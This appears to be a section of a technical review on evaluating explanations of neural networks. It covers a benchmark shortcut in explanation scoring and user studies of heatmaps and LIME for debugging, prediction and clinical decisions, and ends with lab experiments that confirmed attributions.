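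*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) showed that a rule can do very well on such tests while ignoring the description. The public website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for directions that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2. Its positive examples are 17-token passages, usually cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, which is therefore marked. The ninth token is almost never marked in the negative examples.

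For 500 randomly chosen directions, the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 regardless of where the marks in the negative examples fall.

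The finding is about the test data and doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. In the sample Chen checked, the rule and the correct answer disagreed on only 16 examples per model, and the models mostly answered those correctly. The finding also doesn't show that published rankings of descriptions are wrong. Chen used a commercial model to score 49 directions on Neuronpedia's passages and on new passages cut at random positions. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the new passages, though these also differed in length and content. The two sets of scores ranked the directions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

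When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the directions, the score on the new passages dropped to 0.013, so the correct descriptions contained information about the activations. A score of 0.838 is hard to interpret without such a comparison. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description.

A good score can also have little to do with what the network learned. Chen cites a 2026 finding by Heap and colleagues that the usual scores for sparse autoencoders fail to distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that a description may predict when a unit is active but not how the unit affects the output. An engineer who wants to know a unit's effect has to change its activation and run the network again.

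## Whether explanations help people

An explanation can match a network closely and still not help the person reading it. People usually want explanations so they can find faults in a model, predict what it will do, or make better decisions with its help, and each purpose needs its own test. If explanations help people find faults, those people should reject faulty models and still accept sound ones. If explanations help people predict a model's behavior, they should be able to guess its output on new inputs. If explanations help people make decisions, they should be right more often when they see the explanation with the prediction than when they see the prediction alone.

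### Snow and a source tag

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the resulting classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

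| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students saw the same photographs both times, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from looking again. Twelve students had also named snow before they saw any explanation, so a careful person could guess this fault from the two errors.

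In another experiment, people recruited online compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the second version after removing many words that have no bearing on religion. The second version was less accurate on held-out messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages about the same subjects (69.0% against 57.3%), so choosing by the usual test score would mean choosing the worse classifier. Most people chose the second version after seeing explanations of a few messages. More did so when the software picked messages whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible.

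Other recruits marked words that the original classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took each person under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The recruits needed no knowledge of machine learning to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with belief in God.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported a fault that nobody had planted. They applied LRP to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For a photograph of a horse, the heatmap for a deep neural network marked the horse and rider. The heatmap for a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that is not a neural network, marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had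 such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked the heatmap's result by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened significantly, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits establish the fault even for someone who distrusts the heatmap.

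According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a single test image can be enough to expose a classifier's reliance on a tag in horse photographs. But the image has to contain the tag. If a fifth of the horse photographs have one, the chance of seeing it is 20% with one randomly chosen photograph, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

To rely less on luck, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for every photograph in a class, used software to group similar heatmaps, and then looked at the groups. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The same procedure revealed a fault in the neural network, which was recognising aeroplanes by the padding added at the borders to make photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue.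 The researchers had missed the fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

### Planted faults

In both stories, the people telling them already knew what the fault was or had plenty of time to look for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested less prepared users. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings included:

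| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers most firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but they overwhelmingly gave its predictions, not the heatmaps, as the reason. They also rejected a model with random weights in its top layer because its predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on the background. Most said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

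Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. The ratings are a little more encouraging, since with gradients and SmoothGrad the median rating for the background model was two points below that for the sound one. But every tester saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to that difference. People can also judge a dog's breed for themselves, and might rely more on heatmaps in a task they know nothing about.

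A second experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a control group that saw only the classifiers' predictions. The other participants also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training examples ranked highest by influence functions, or results from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that somebody has defined in advance, such as stripes. In total, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale, and about half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features but not others.

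| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people became less sure of it but did not reject it. The influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, which suggests that people became more doubtful in general and could not tell the models apart. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV produced a one-point gap between the ratings of the sound and faulty models in every comparison, but a gap that small would not stop many people from using a defective model.

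### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

An engineer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag can choose an X-ray with the tag, compute the attribution for the class the tag is thought to favour, and check whether the tag stands out. Discovering an unsuspected fault is harder, because the engineer has to come across an image that contains the feature responsible, notice that feature among everything else the heatmap marks, and realise that it shouldn't affect the classification.

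Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps themselves, using hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds as spurious features. When an X-ray contained the tag or the stripes, the heatmaps usually marked them. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blur, which has no outline. The heatmaps often marked even a visible tag as important in models that did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a fault is even harder to see because the scanner's effects need not appear in any one part of the image.

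To make sure that their faulty models really were faulty, they used a test that needs no explanation method. It takes images that the model does not assign to class $c$, adds the suspected feature, and counts how often the answer becomes $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(\text{answer is } c \text{ with the feature} \;\big|\; \text{answer is not } c \text{ without it}\big)$$

A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every feature and class. An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can run the same test by pasting the tag onto other X-rays, and will learn more from this than from a heatmap. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects, but the evidence from users is weakest for those faults.

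*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown spurious features, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. The 2026 watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, which involved no users, gives further reason for caution because heatmaps highlighted watermarks whether or not training had made them informative. The successes and failures are compatible because Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts who examined thousands of heatmaps and then edited the images, whereas participants in the planted-fault studies saw a few examples and could not run the model themselves.

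### Predicting the model

If an explanation shows people how a model works, they should be able to predict its output on inputs for which they have no explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. In one task, the students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new inputs, then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted how the model would respond to an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal chose the examples so that students could not do well by giving the correct answers instead of the model's.

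The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from a table of personal data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on the table. The next table gives the change in percentage points once they had explanations. The first two columns group all the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by task:

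| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule that is enough for the prediction | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps that would change the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gains of 11.3 points for LIME and 9.5 for prototypes are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The margins of error are between 8 and 13 points, so the other explanations could still help by several points. Students always saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gains. The prototype result is not strictly about post-hoc explanation, because the network had its prototypes built in, as ProtoPNet does.

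In one example where the explanations failed, the model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, but rated it negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. According to the rule explanation, "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but this doesn't show how the model rates the review without that word. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, so the changes seemed unimportant. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem describes a similar gap between a score for one input and the effect of changing that input.

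The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with explanations they rated higher. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but they did not clearly help. Asking users whether they like or understand an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they predict with it.

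*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which removes the practice effect. In each of three sessions, they studied five photographs with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs on seven new photographs without heatmaps. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what stands out in a photograph, computed without the model, to check whether any map makes people pay closer attention.

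The three tasks were a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier of leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The score is the accuracy of people who saw maps divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, combined over the sessions. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the husky and wolf classifier's output 84.1% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without maps, a ratio of 1.34.

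| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, but none of the methods helped with the foxes. The husky result is better evidence than the original 2016 result because it comes from comparing separate groups and measuring predictions instead of trust.

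Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. To predict the husky and wolf classifier's output, a person only needs to know that it looks at the background, and even a coarse map shows that. But if the map for a fox highlights the ears, the person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, the researchers tested only three tasks, which differ in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not yet established.

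They also scored each method with a deletion test, the usual measure of faithfulness. Methods with better scores did not produce more useful maps, and if anything their maps were less useful. A map can be faithful but too intricate for anyone to learn from. The deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that inaccurate maps are more useful.

More recent tools also explain the heatmap in writing. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) had an AI model describe heatmaps and other analyses of a 7-billion-parameter language model in plain language. An automatic check found that 181 of 204 factual claims about the heatmaps (89%) matched the underlying numbers. Among 18 computer science students, novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, and experts answered all of them correctly.

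Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap between novices and experts to mean that the descriptions helped beginners. But the scores were so high that the questions may have been easy, and the study didn't compare people with and without the descriptions. The students found the heatmap page the hardest to use. The study didn't ask them to predict the model's output on new inputs, so it gives no reason to revise the earlier results.

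### Making decisions with a model

Explanations might help people decide when to follow a model and when to overrule it. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly a fraction $a$ of the time. If the person overrules a fraction $o$ of its right answers and corrects a fraction $c$ of its wrong ones, the two together are right a fraction

$$a(1 - o) + (1 - a)\,c$$

of the time. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a person who corrects 40% of its errors but also overrules 10% of its right answers brings the total down to 82.5%. The better the model, the fewer right answers the person can afford to overrule. With a model that is right 95% of the time and the same 40% of errors corrected, the limit is about 2%.

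*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which people judged ImageNet photographs and pictures of dog breeds with an AI system's help. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the nearest training examples. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people using the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. As in Colin and colleagues' experiments, automatic scores for heatmaps were a poor guide to how well people did with them.

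Doctors have more knowledge to check a heatmap against, but the gains have been small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant and corresponds to about 7 of 875 readings. The surgeons also always saw the heatmap condition last. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability, which is not evidence that it improves diagnoses.

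*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised study in *JAMA*, tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps as explanations. A model with a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. This difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, so the heatmaps did little or nothing to offset the harm from the biased model.

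*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one of the more favourable results, but the study used a mock-up algorithm and included only cases in which its advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow advice more readily will raise their accuracy, but it would lower their accuracy when the advice is wrong.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports, and it did include wrong predictions. When people's own judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, judgements shifted to the correct answer once people saw the explanation. The explanation may have drawn their attention to a passage they could interpret for themselves. Interpreting a sentence in a report is easier than interpreting a bright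 patch on an X-ray, so this finding doesn't contradict the *JAMA* result.

### Checking an explanation in the laboratory

Scientists can use an attribution to form a hypothesis and then test it by experiment. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Wong and colleagues measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to score about 12 million more compounds. For the promising ones, they searched for a part of the molecule that was enough by itself for a high predicted activity, and grouped the compounds by these parts. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active ones were more common in the groups suggested by the explanations. One group worked against bacteria resistant to standard antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

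Avsec and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network to predict from a DNA sequence where certain proteins bind, and used DeepLIFT to find the letters in the sequence that its predictions depended on. The results suggested that some pairs of proteins help each other bind, but that one helps more than the other. They then changed individual letters with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the resulting changes in binding supported this.

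These checks matter because even a faithful attribution describes only the network. If Wong and colleagues' networks had relied on a quirk of the original measurements, the new compounds would probably have failed in the laboratory. A doctor looking at a heatmap for one patient usually has no such test, so a misleading heatmap can go unnoticed.

A successful experiment provides limited evidence about the attribution. A compound may kill bacteria because of a part of the molecule that the explanation left out, and the network may have scored it highly for that reason. A stricter test would compare compounds that have the highlighted part with equally high-scoring compounds that lack it. Confirmed leads are also more likely to be published than failed ones, so a few successes can't show how often an attribution gives scientists a correct lead.
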